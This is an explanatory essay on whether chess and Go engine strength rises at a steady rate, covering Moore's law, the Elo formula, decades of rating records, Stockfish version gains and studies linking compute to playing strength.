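# Does game-playing AI improve at a steady exponential rate, and can doubling trends forecast it?

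## What is being asked, and how playing strength is measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice or hidden information. Computer programs have played chess since the 1950s. At first they were much weaker than a club player, and now they are much stronger than any human. In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, won a match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals. Over the same decades computer chips improved with unusual regularity, a pattern known as Moore's law. People who know both histories often ask whether the strength of game-playing programs also doubles on a schedule, and whether that schedule could be used to predict when a program will reach a higher level.

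That question contains three claims, and one can hold without the others.

- Playing strength itself doubles at a regular interval.
- The inputs double, above all compute (the amount of calculation a program uses), while strength rises by equal steps. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, defend this view for chess and Go.
- Anyone who fits a line to past results can extend it and read off the date of a milestone. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, researchers who study the pace of AI progress rely on something close to this: they assume that the best program's rating rises in a straight line, and they express any jump above the line as the number of years of ordinary progress it equals.

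Compute could double at regular intervals while playing strength stalled. Even if strength rose steadily for thirty years, a forecast of when AI would beat the human champion could still be wrong because the forecaster had misjudged how strong the champion was.

### What Moore's law counts

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his prediction. He predicted how many components a chip would have at the size where each component costs least, which is a narrower measure than "computer power". On a smaller chip, each component carries a larger share of the cost of the package, and on a larger one, too many chips come out faulty. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the number at about 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected the rate to hold for at least ten years, which meant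 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, he had drawn a line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

It still worked, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down into its causes to see how long it could last. Complexity should have risen about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together, leaving a factor of about 100. He credited the remainder to better circuit and device design, which wasted less of the chip's surface. Chips could keep growing and lines could keep shrinking, but he thought the design savings were nearly used up, with perhaps a factor of four to come. He therefore expected the pace to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling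 every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

The physicist-engineer Carver Mead named Moore's law, and the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers treated the predicted curve as a target they had to meet. A whole industry spent money to stay on that curve, which is a reason for some caution in applying the pattern to anything else. By 2022, Thompson and colleagues described Moore's law as breaking down. They also found that the builders of large systems had been increasing their compute faster than the hardware improved by paying for more of it, so the compute behind a program and the number of transistors on a chip can grow at different rates.

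Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning that the quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years, then after t years it stands at

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

With a doubling time of one year, ten years multiply the quantity by 1,024. With a doubling time of two years they multiply it by only 32, so Moore's revision was a large one. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

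log N = log N₀ + (log 2 / T) × t,

and this is the equation of a straight line in t, with a slope that depends only on the doubling time. Hence the habit of plotting such data on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward stands for multiplication by the same factor. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that his early points fell close to a straight line on a plot of this sort, starting from the single transistor of 1959, and that he just extended it. Sixteen doublings from one component make 65,536.

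A straight line on an ordinary axis means equal additions each year. This is easy to distinguish from exponential growth when counting transistors. It is harder with games, because the usual measure of playing strength looks like an ordinary scale but has a logarithm built into it.

### How an engine chooses a move

According to Thompson and colleagues, a program that plays a board game (an engine) looks ahead and judges the positions it finds. Looking ahead is called search. The engine lists its possible moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on, producing a branching tree. One move by one player is a ply. The tree soon grows too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and gives each position there a number for how promising it looks. It then works backwards through the tree, keeping the branch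 with the highest number on its own turns and assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Finally, it plays the move that comes out best.

If each player had ten possible moves at every turn, looking four plies ahead would mean judging 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead would mean judging a million. Each further ply multiplies the work, which suggests that doubling the compute need not double how far ahead a program looks or how well it plays. Alan Turing's chess program of the early 1950s looked two moves ahead. No computer could run it, so he worked it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. Deep Blue could calculate 200 million positions per second. This method is much harder to use in Go, which has about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each side, compared with 400 in chess.

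For decades programmers wrote the rules for judging positions themselves, counting pieces and rewarding features that good players valued. Later engines used a neural network instead, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers on many games until the output is a good guide to who will win. Go programs also use the network to identify promising moves, so that the search can skip most of the tree. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, as an example of an engine that relies heavily on judgment rather than depth. Faster chips deepen the search of any existing program more or less automatically, but better judgment may need new ideas, which have no obvious doubling time.

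### The Elo formula

Go players traditionally describe strength by rank. Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and amateur dan ranks then count up from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, with smaller gaps between ranks. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, a free move at the start that gives the weaker player an even chance.

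Chess uses numbers, and so do most comparisons of engines in either game. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for the United States Chess Federation around 1960 and explained it at length in a book, Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

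When a player rated 2000 faces one rated 1800, D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76 points per game. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish between these results.

Ratings then change with results. Under the regulations of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), an established adult player below 2400 gains or loses 20 times the gap between actual and expected score. Our 2000 player gains 20 × 0.24, or about 5 points, for beating the 1800 player and loses about 15 for losing. A player whose rating is too low keeps scoring above expectation, so the rating rises until it is accurate.

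The logarithm comes into view once the expected score becomes odds, that is, the player's expected score divided by the opponent's. A line of algebra gives

odds = 10^(D/400).

So a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points to 100 to 1. The odds double with every additional D points, where 10^(D/400) = 2, so D = 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. A lead of 120 points makes the odds 2 to 1 (an expected score of two thirds), 240 points 4 to 1, and 360 points 8 to 1. FIDE's conversion table roughly agrees, with expected scores of 0.66 and 0.34 for differences of 114 to 121 points.

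This formula assumes that odds multiply along a chain of players. Elo begins his account of the logistic curve, which the formula uses, with three players: the first has certain odds against the second, and the second has other odds against the third. If both odds were 10 to 1, for example, the first player's odds against the third would be 100 to 1. When odds multiply, their logarithms add, and rating points are those logarithms on a convenient scale.

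The 120-point rule is exact only for this curve. Elo originally assumed that a player's performances follow a bell curve around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and FIDE's tables are still based on that assumption. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from FIDE's older handbook, calls the formula a close approximation to the tables. The two are close when the rating difference is small, but at 500 points the formula gives an expected score of 0.947, or odds of 18 to 1, while the table gives 0.96, or 24 to 1. Estimated odds between two engines hundreds of points apart therefore depend partly on which curve is used.

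### One record, three shapes

Suppose an engine gains exactly 40 rating points a year for thirty years, and that its makers keep the original version to play against.

| Year | Rating gain | Odds against the original | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

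The rating follows a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, doubling every three years (120 divided by 40). The expected score rises quickly and then flattens, following the upper half of a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of growth that approaches a ceiling. All three columns describe the same engine and the same games, but someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that progress had almost stopped by year 20.

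So whether progress is exponential depends on the scale used to measure strength. If strength means odds, saying that it doubles regularly is the same as saying that ratings rise by a constant amount per year. We still have to test whether the yearly rating gain is constant, but the result will be the same whether we use ratings or odds.

The same goes for compute. If every doubling of compute adds 60 points, then the rating rises only with the logarithm of compute, which looks like a poor return. But 60 points multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so the odds grow as the square root of compute, and quadrupling compute doubles them. Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding, that exponentially more compute buys only linear improvement, with the power laws that economists usually assume. That contrast is well founded for weather forecasts, where they measure error in degrees. For chess and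 Go, it comes partly from measuring output in Elo, because the square-root relation between compute and odds is itself a power law.

Neither scale is the true one. Doubling the odds does not mean that an engine understands the game twice as well or finds twice as many good moves. Elo preferred the scale that measures strength by differences, and compared it to temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. He also noted that a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" makes sense, is appropriate for the logistic curve.

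### What a rating cannot show

As the comparison with temperature also shows, Elo ratings have no natural zero, so a program rated 3000 can't be called twice as strong as one rated 1500. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, but the doubling from 1500 to 3000 would become a rise from 2500 to 4000, a factor of 1.6. Elo wrote that the numbers attached to any level of skill are "entirely arbitrary", and he kept 2000 as a reference point mainly because players were used to it. Administrators sometimes shift the numbers. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) describes how FIDE compressed the lower part of its list on 1 March 2024 to bring expected scores back into line with results. The conversion raised a player at 1500 to 1700 without any improvement in their play.

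A rating also depends on the pool of opponents it was earned against. Engines now earn theirs mostly against other engines, on rating lists that volunteers compile from very large numbers of games, while humans earn theirs against humans. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Among humans, the weaker player scored somewhat better than the formula predicts, while among engines the stronger one did. In his fitted model, a 3400 engine playing white against a 3200 engine has an advantage of 119 points beyond the rating difference, although playing white is worth only about 39 points on average. A 200-point lead on an engine list therefore represents a different degree of superiority from a 200-point lead on the FIDE list, and a chart that joins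 human-era ratings to engine-era ratings does not have a consistent scale.

The formula also gives no definite rating difference when one player wins every game, because only an infinite lead yields a score of 100%. FIDE's table lists a notional 800 points for this case. Testers therefore infer odds of 1,000 to 1 between engines thirty years apart through a chain of intermediate opponents. To observe such odds directly, they would need thousands of games, nearly all won by the same side.

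Draws distort ratings most among the strongest players, who draw more often. In Milvang's data on human tournaments, 22% of games end in a draw when the two players' ratings average 1800, and 40% when they average 2400. Among engines of nearly equal rating, Berg found that draw rates rose with rating, from 46% to 84%. If 22% of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 0.89, which FIDE's table converts into a lead of 351 points. If 84% are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores only 0.58, a lead of 57 points. (An engine that much better would presumably turn some of the draws into wins, so the real effect is milder.) The Elo scale therefore compresses as play approaches the point where neither side makes a losing mistake. If chess is a draw with best play, which nobody has proved, even a perfect engine might be rated only slightly above its nearest rival, and a flattening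 curve of engine ratings could result from the growing share of draws as easily as from programmers running out of ideas.

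## The case for a steady trend: chess and Go ratings over the decades

If playing strength rises by the same number of rating points every year, a forecaster needs only today's rating and the yearly gain to predict when an engine will reach a given level. Researchers have measured that gain for both chess and Go. Over decades, the chess record looks surprisingly like a straight line given that it begins on a 1950s mainframe, though over a few years ratings often jump and then level off.

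### The yearly gain in chess

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, pieced the chess record together from old rating lists and other people's estimates. She concluded that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over the previous four decades. The early part of the record is weaker because it rests on reconstructions, such as a 1994 article in which L. Stephen Coles calculated a gain of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. From the mid-1980s on, she could use the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose testers play programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament speed. The top rating on that list at the end of each year rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year.

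AI Impacts used the same list to look for years between 1984 and 2018 in which the best rating jumped above the trend. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. That test is easy to pass, because at 50 points a year only a program 500 points above the trend would fail it. Such a program would be expected to outscore the one the trend predicted by about 18 to 1. The only smaller jump AI Impacts thought worth discussing, in 2008, equaled just four years of progress, which is stronger evidence of a steady trend.

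These two results partly share a source. AI Impacts took its ratings from Wikipedia's copy of the SSDF list, which it had not verified, and Grace's smooth stretch from 1985 to 2007 comes from a Wikipedia table of the same list.

Thompson and colleagues provide a better check, since they built their own history of chess programs, from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 at the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. Unlike the SSDF list, their history uses games against humans for the years up to 2006. They found an average gain of 37.6 points a year.

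The studies therefore agree more on the shape of the trend than on its slope. But the slope greatly affects forecast dates. A program 1,000 points short of a target would need 20 years to reach it at 50 points a year and almost 27 years at 37.6.

### What the rates mean as odds

Because a lead of about 120 points doubles the odds, each yearly gain has a matching doubling time.

| Game and source | Period | Elo points a year | Odds against a fixed opponent double every | Odds after ten years, from an even start |
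|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Grace | four decades to 2013 | about 50 | 2.4 years | 18 to 1 |
| Chess, Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 37.6 | 3.2 years | 9 to 1 |
| Go, Thompson and colleagues | from the 1970s | 84 | 1.4 years | 126 to 1 |

The first of these doubling times is close to the two years of Moore's law, but this is probably a coincidence, because Go programs ran on chips from the same industry and their odds doubled in little more than half the time.

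The odds double only against a fixed opponent, meaning an old program kept unchanged, because this year's rivals have improved too. Gaining 50 points a year for forty years adds up to 2,000 points, or odds of 100,000 to 1. Testers can only infer such odds through a chain of intermediate opponents.

### Go: about a stone a year

For Go, Grace found progress of about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Some of her evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. The winning program went on to play strong teenagers, rated about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as its handicap shrank. Programs cut the handicap by a little under a stone a year, though unevenly: in one year the record went from 17 stones to 13, and in another three years it did not move. (The challenge went down in steps of two stones, so some unevenness was built in.)

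Later data come from KGS, a Go server where programs play against people. The engine Zen19 gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go, warned that estimates from before the KGS period are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

The 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues report need more careful interpretation than the chess figures. They inferred each program's rank from the rank of its human opponent and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks to Elo with the European Go Federation's formula. A 120-point gain on this scale may not double the odds of winning, so the 1.4 years in the table is a rough figure. Their data also include AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, which they put at 5135 when the top human stood at 3800. A few data points that high at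 the end of a series steepen the whole trend line. Grace's data stop in 2013, before AlphaGo.

### The jump of 2008

The largest break in the SSDF list came in 2008 and had two causes. The SSDF's testers moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer to a newer machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, the engine Deep Rybka 3 replaced an older version of Rybka at the top of the list.

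Grace separated Rybka's improvement from the effect of new hardware by looking at lists that had not changed their hardware. CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engine Grand Tournament), both run by volunteers, showed large jumps at about the same time, so Rybka's improvement was real. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points bigger than theirs, which is also how much the average program on the SSDF list gained from the new machine. At the usual 50 points a year, a four-year jump is about 200 points. Subtracting 120 for the hardware leaves about 80 for Rybka, or a year and a half of normal progress. This is my own rough calculation from rounded numbers, but it makes the break look much less dramatic.

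Sudden jumps are much easier to see on the CCRL list, where testers adjust playing time to a standard computer, so the ratings mostly reflect progress in the programs. Grace writes that virtually all of the progress from 2006 to 2013 seems to have come in one jump, but her chart shows two, in 2006 and 2008, each when a new version of Rybka took the lead. Twelve other changes among the leading programs are barely visible. In 2013 she interpreted the record as decades of steady progress, then a leap in 2008, then no further progress. Some movements on such charts don't reflect changes in playing strength. At the start of 2012, every top engine on the CEGT list fell by around 200 points at once, which can only be due to a change of method.

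The best argument for the steady trend is that the plateau ended. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, had a CCRL rating of 2892, and Thompson and colleagues give 3547 for the leader in July 2021. The top rating therefore rose 655 points in about fifteen years, or about 43 a year, although CCRL adjusted its methods during that time and the two figures may not assume the same number of processors. Schröder (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, posted yearly statistics for the same period on a forum for engine programmers. One reader was puzzled that the progression was almost linear, with no visible jump in 2020, when leading engines began to evaluate positions with small neural networks.

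So a leap followed by a pause can leave the long-run average unchanged. This helps more with long forecasts than short ones, since a four-year error is tolerable over twenty years but would ruin a three-year forecast. Individual programs also deviate more from the trend line than yearly leaders do. When Thompson and colleagues fit ratings to compute instead of dates, the typical error was 180 points in chess and 396 in Go, each equal to nearly five years of progress at that game's average rate.

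### Are the points worth what they used to be?

Many of the engines that play each other on the rating lists have similar styles. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, suggested in the discussion under Schröder's post that the reported gains might reflect skill at "a single trick (tactics)" more than better chess. He wanted to see the same engines play a different kind of opponent, such as Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), which relies on a large neural network and searches far fewer positions.

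Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, replied that he had already done it. He had run programs from about 2000 Elo up to the newest versions of Stockfish and Dragon against Lc0, and the rating gaps between them were about a third smaller than in the published lists. He called the progress "real but overstated". His evidence is a forum summary without error margins, but he tested a wide range of programs and had no obvious reason to understate his own engine's gains.

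If he is right, 50 points a year become about 33, and the odds double every 3.6 years instead of every 2.4. The trend line stays straight if the inflation is the same in every period, but it bends if some periods are more inflated than others. The chess series of Thompson and colleagues is vulnerable to uneven inflation because it switches from human opponents to engine opponents in 2006. Suppose engine ratings rose 50 points a year during the last 13 years of that series and a third of the rise was inflation. Then about 215 points out of a total rise of some 2,300 are spurious, and the average drops from 37.6 to around 34 points a year, which would lower the slope but hardly refute the trend.

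Kaufman also described a distortion in the opposite direction. CCRL calculates its ratings with a program called BayesElo, which shrinks the rating gaps between engines as draws become more common. He guessed that this effect had once shrunk gaps by perhaps 10%, and that by 2021 it might be removing as much as half of the rating gains of new top versions. Progress on such a list would appear to slow even if engines were improving as fast as before.

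### Does the line still hold?

Most of the recent evidence concerns Stockfish, the free engine that has led most rating lists for years. At the start of 2020, the Stockfish project put version 11 at 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero two years earlier, a gain of 75 points a year. Version 12 added a neural network later in 2020. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that it gained an estimated 130 points or so over version 11, equal to a little under two years of progress at the earlier rate.

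Since then, the developers have announced similar gains for each major version over the previous one: up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 for Stockfish 17, up to 46 for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19. These figures don't show a steady yearly trend, because the releases came seven to sixteen months apart. The developers choose when to publish, and may wait until they have about 45 points to show.

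We can date the gains using results from Pohl (2026), an independent tester who plays each version against Stockfish 19 in 3,000 long games on one processor thread.

| Stockfish version | Date of last change to the code | Rating on Pohl's list | Points a year since the version above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 June 2023 | 3811 | |
| 17 | 16 September 2024 | 3846 | 29 |
| 18 | 31 January 2026 | 3875 | 21 |
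| 19 | 5 September 2026 | 3905 | 50 |

Over the whole period, Stockfish gained 94 points in just under 3.2 years, or about 30 a year, so its odds against version 16 doubled roughly every four years. At the old rate of 50 a year, it would have gained 159. The quick gain at the end may be partly luck, since most of these ratings have a margin of nine points either way, but a development version from late November 2026 was rated another 15 points higher.

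Pohl's measured gains are about two thirds of the developers' "up to" figures. Schröder found a similar shortfall in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, where Stockfish 15 scored 37.1% in 3,000 games against Stockfish 18. That score corresponds to a gap of 92 rating points, while the gains the developers announced add up to 142.

Even these tests rely on unbalanced openings to limit draws. Pohl starts every game from a position that favors White, and the engines play it from both sides. In his 39,000 games, White won 36.5%, Black won only 41 games (0.1%), and 63% were draws. A stronger engine now gains mainly by converting White's advantage more often and surviving more often as Black. With solid openings, the differences nearly disappear. On the list of SCCT (2026), a hobby tester who used what he calls strong openings, 73% of the leaders' games were drawn and Stockfish 18 rated three points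 above Stockfish 17, with a margin of error of five. The same step between versions therefore measures as 46, 29 or 3 points, depending on who tests it and how the games begin.

The top engines also have similar ratings on the established lists. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) ranked Stockfish 11 first with 3558 points. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rated Stockfish 12 slightly lower, at 3549, although its developers' tests had shown it to be much stronger than Stockfish 11. Error margins of more than 40 points account for part of the discrepancy, and changes in the pool of opponents may account for more.

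CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, shows a similar pattern. The top rating rose from 4090 in December 2025 (CCRL, 2025) to 4101 in September 2026 (Banks, 2026). That 11-point gain is hard to distinguish from noise, since Stockfish 18's rating fell from 4103 in the spring (CCRL, 2026) to 4093 by September, although its code had not changed. On a third CCRL list, for a variant called Chess324, the same engine is rated 3829.

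These ratings are no longer comparable to human ones. Pohl calls his points "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines have had no realistic human rating since they became superhuman. On his scale, ratings are still rising, at a little over half the pace that Grace found for earlier decades. Ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the programs are improving more slowly or whether better play leads to more draws. Which explanation is right matters little to a forecaster, because a forecast that extended the 50-point line from the summer of 2023 was more than a year ahead of the engines by September 2026.

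## The case that computing power doubles and strength rises by equal steps

The ratings of chess programs have risen in a nearly straight line for a long time, although nothing about writing these programs obviously produces the same improvement every year. Steady growth in computing power may explain the regularity. The compute behind the best programs multiplies by a similar factor each year, and each multiplication adds about the same number of rating points. On this view, compute grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, and ratings rise in a straight line because they follow the logarithm of compute.

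### Why multiplying compute should add points

Suppose an engine considers b moves in each position and searches d plies deep. It has to judge roughly b^d positions, so the compute C that it needs is

C ≈ b^d, which gives d ≈ log C / log b.

Each extra ply multiplies the work by b. If each ply also adds the same number of rating points, e, then

rating = constant + (e / log₁₀ b) × log₁₀ C,

and every tenfold increase in compute adds e / log₁₀ b points.

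In practice b is much smaller than the number of legal moves, because an engine that has found one strong reply to a bad move can stop looking at the other replies. A reasonable value of b for good chess programs of around 1980 is 5.5. If each extra ply adds 200 points, ten times the compute adds about 1.35 plies and 270 points, while a doubling adds about 81 points.

Engines can use extra compute to look further ahead or to judge each position more carefully. Most programs balance the two, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but the formula covers only the first. A more doubtful assumption is that every ply adds the same strength. The tenth ply could easily add less than the fifth, since a mistake that takes ten plies to show is rarer than one that takes five.

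### What one more ply is worth

Ken Thompson, the Bell Labs engineer who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, tested this in the early 1980s, when Belle was the computer world champion. (He is not the Thompson of Thompson and colleagues.) He played Belle against a copy that differed only in searching one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this and later experiments. In 1982, an extra ply was worth 246 points on average over depths of 3 to 8 plies. In 1983, Condon and Thompson tested depths of 4 to 9 plies and got 217, with a slight hint that the gains shrank from the sixth ply on.

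Other programmers found similar gains with their own programs, of 195 rating points a ply for Hitech, 228 for Phoenix and about 200 for The Turk. When versions of The Turk played each other, the deeper-searching version's share of the match points even rose with depth. The early evidence favored equal gains from each extra ply, which surprised people because nearly everyone had expected the benefit of extra search to taper off.

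Heinz thought that the matches in all these experiments were too short to show whether the gain from an extra ply shrinks with depth. Each of Belle's matches lasted 20 games. A player with a 246-point lead should score about 16 points out of 20, but by Heinz's formula for the margin of error, that score is compatible with a true average anywhere from 12.5 to 19.5, or a lead of about 90 to more than 600 rating points. Twenty games are enough to show that an extra ply helps, but not whether the ninth ply helps as much as the fourth. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

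He then ran matches of that length with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, for 14,650 games in all. The table below shows his results. The last column, added here, leaves out draws and converts the ratio of wins to losses into rating points.

| Search depths | Games drawn | Gain from the extra ply | Gain with draws left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 30.5% | 159 | 250 |
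| 7 against 6 | 35.5% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 40.4% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 45.3% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 against 9 | 48.5% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 against 10 | 51.3% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 against 11 | 52.4% | 84 | 191 |

The twelfth ply of search adds half as much strength as the seventh. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 plies are smaller than those at 6 to 8, though he could not determine how fast they shrink. These results, which come from one program, are the best evidence against equal steps in chess.

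Draws account for a good part of the decline. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but as depth increased, it drew games that it would have won at shallower depths. With draws excluded, the gain still falls, though much more gently, and it barely changes between 8 and 11 plies. Rating forecasts still have to account for the compression because draws count toward ratings. However, the table is weaker evidence than it first appears that deeper search stops finding better moves.

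### Sixty years of programs on one line

The steps look more even in the historical record, where the programs changed too, than in self-play experiments, which keep the program fixed and vary the search depth. Thompson and colleagues plotted each program's rating against the logarithm of the compute it used while playing, and fitted a straight line. They measured compute as positions examined per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go.

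Across 31 chess programs, ten times the compute was associated with 242 more Elo points (standard error 16). The Deep Blue team had planned on 200. Across 104 observations in Go, ten times the compute was associated with 246 more points (standard error 24). With each extra ply of search taking 5.5 times the work, the chess figure is equivalent to about 180 points per ply, slightly below Belle's results and slightly above the best of Fritz's.

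Compute predicts a program's strength fairly well in chess but less well in Go. R², the share of the variation in ratings that the fitted line accounts for, is 0.88 in chess and 0.49 in Go, so about half of the variation among Go programs must come from something other than compute.

Multiplying the points per tenfold by the growth of compute gives a yearly gain. Compute in chess grew by a factor of 10^0.14 a year, or 38%, which is a doubling every 2.15 years. So

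242 × 0.14 ≈ 34 points a year,

out of the 37.6 that chess programs actually gained. In Go, compute grew by 10^0.29 a year, nearly a doubling, and 246 × 0.29 gives 71 of the 84 yearly points. That sum is rougher, because the compute data begin in 1990 and the ratings in the 1970s. (Thompson and colleagues put the total growth of compute in Go at 390 million-fold, which fits the yearly rate over about thirty years. Elsewhere they write "one hundred billion-fold", which does not.)

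These figures also help explain why Go ratings rose more than twice as fast as chess ratings. If a tenfold increase in compute adds about 245 points in either game, the difference comes from compute, whose logarithm grew about twice as fast in Go. The rule is more persuasive because it fits both games.

### Did the compute cause the gains?

Any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will correlate. Cinema ticket prices have also risen since 1957, and a regression of chess ratings on the logarithm of those prices would probably fit well too.

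The calculation that attributes 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year to compute doesn't solve this problem, because it would give about the same result if compute had no effect. If a program's strength depended only on the year it was written, and compute grew over the same years without affecting strength, the regression would still find a relationship between the two. Multiplying its slope by the growth rate of compute should then give the yearly gain times the R² of compute against time, which Thompson and colleagues report as 0.88 for chess. The result is 33 points a year, almost the same as the 34 from the real data.

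Thompson and colleagues know that correlated trends are a problem, and they don't rest their case on the statistics. They argue that engineers in these fields have already tested whether more computing power helps. American weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a faster computer would improve the forecast. Thompson and colleagues add that organizations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers, which would be odd if the machines made no difference. They allow that this argument is less convincing for chess after 1997, when hardware costs began to fall.

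The chess self-play matches are experiments of this kind. The two copies of Belle or Fritz differ only in search depth, and the deeper one wins, so compute certainly causes strength. It is still unclear how much of the historical rise compute caused, because later programs had better programming techniques as well as faster machines, and a regression on compute alone attributes the effects of both to compute.

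A standard way to remove a shared trend is to test whether the rating jumps when compute jumps from one entry to the next. Thompson and colleagues ran this test. In Go, a tenfold increase in compute still went with 209 points, not far from the earlier 246. In chess, the figure dropped to 93 points, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. They note that the test is harsh, because programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. The chess test was also extremely noisy, with a typical error of 1,767 points, about three quarters of the total gain by chess programs since 1957. It could hardly have detected an effect of the expected size, so its result is a poor reason to reject the theory, but it also gives the theory little support.

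A more direct reason to think that 34 out of 37.6 is too high is that it leaves less than 4 points a year for better programs. The top rating on CCRL's hardware-adjusted list rose by about 43 points a year between 2006 and 2021, and faster playing hardware can explain little of that. Grace put hardware's share at roughly half, from noisy estimates. Thompson and colleagues nearly concede the point in their conclusion, where they credit the gains to computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". The 242 points are best read as the gain that accompanied a tenfold increase in compute while programmers kept working, rather than as the effect of hardware alone.

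### Training the same program with different amounts of compute

Researchers can remove the effects of different machines and programmers by training one kind of program many times and varying only its size and training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two opposite sides. He chose Hex because its board can be any size, so he could make the problem harder as well as the program bigger.

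Jones used AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network learns entirely from games against itself. He trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play each other in about 700 million games. To fix the rating scale, he also played the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating to zero.

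On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. It began no better than random play, then climbed in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, at about 500 points for each tenfold increase, until it levelled off at perfect play. Jones had wondered whether he would see sudden spikes when a network hit on some key insight, but the climb was smooth.

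Larger boards shifted the line but did not change its shape much. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much. Jones also predicted results on larger boards by fitting the pattern to smaller ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added board sizes to the fit. Extrapolation worked well here, but the rules, the method and the measuring scale all stayed the same.

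He then varied how much the networks searched while playing. Ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the playing compute at the same strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Counting only one kind of compute, as Thompson and colleagues did with playing compute, therefore misses part of what makes a program strong.

### A logarithm and a power law at once

Jones described his result as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that researchers had overlooked the power law in results like this because they measured strength in Elo. If each tenfold increase in compute adds c points, then for a player with compute C₁ against one with compute C₂,

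odds = (C₁/C₂)^(c/400).

For chess, 242/400 is about 0.6, so the odds grow as compute to the power 0.6. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and it takes a little over three times the compute to double them.

Neumann and Gros tested the rule on two more games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five on a board whose quarters rotate after each move. Neumann and Gros trained each size of network six times to make sure the results weren't due to luck, and rated 1,326 AI players for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. Pentago offers up to 288 moves a turn and Connect Four at most seven, but in both games the odds of winning grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55.

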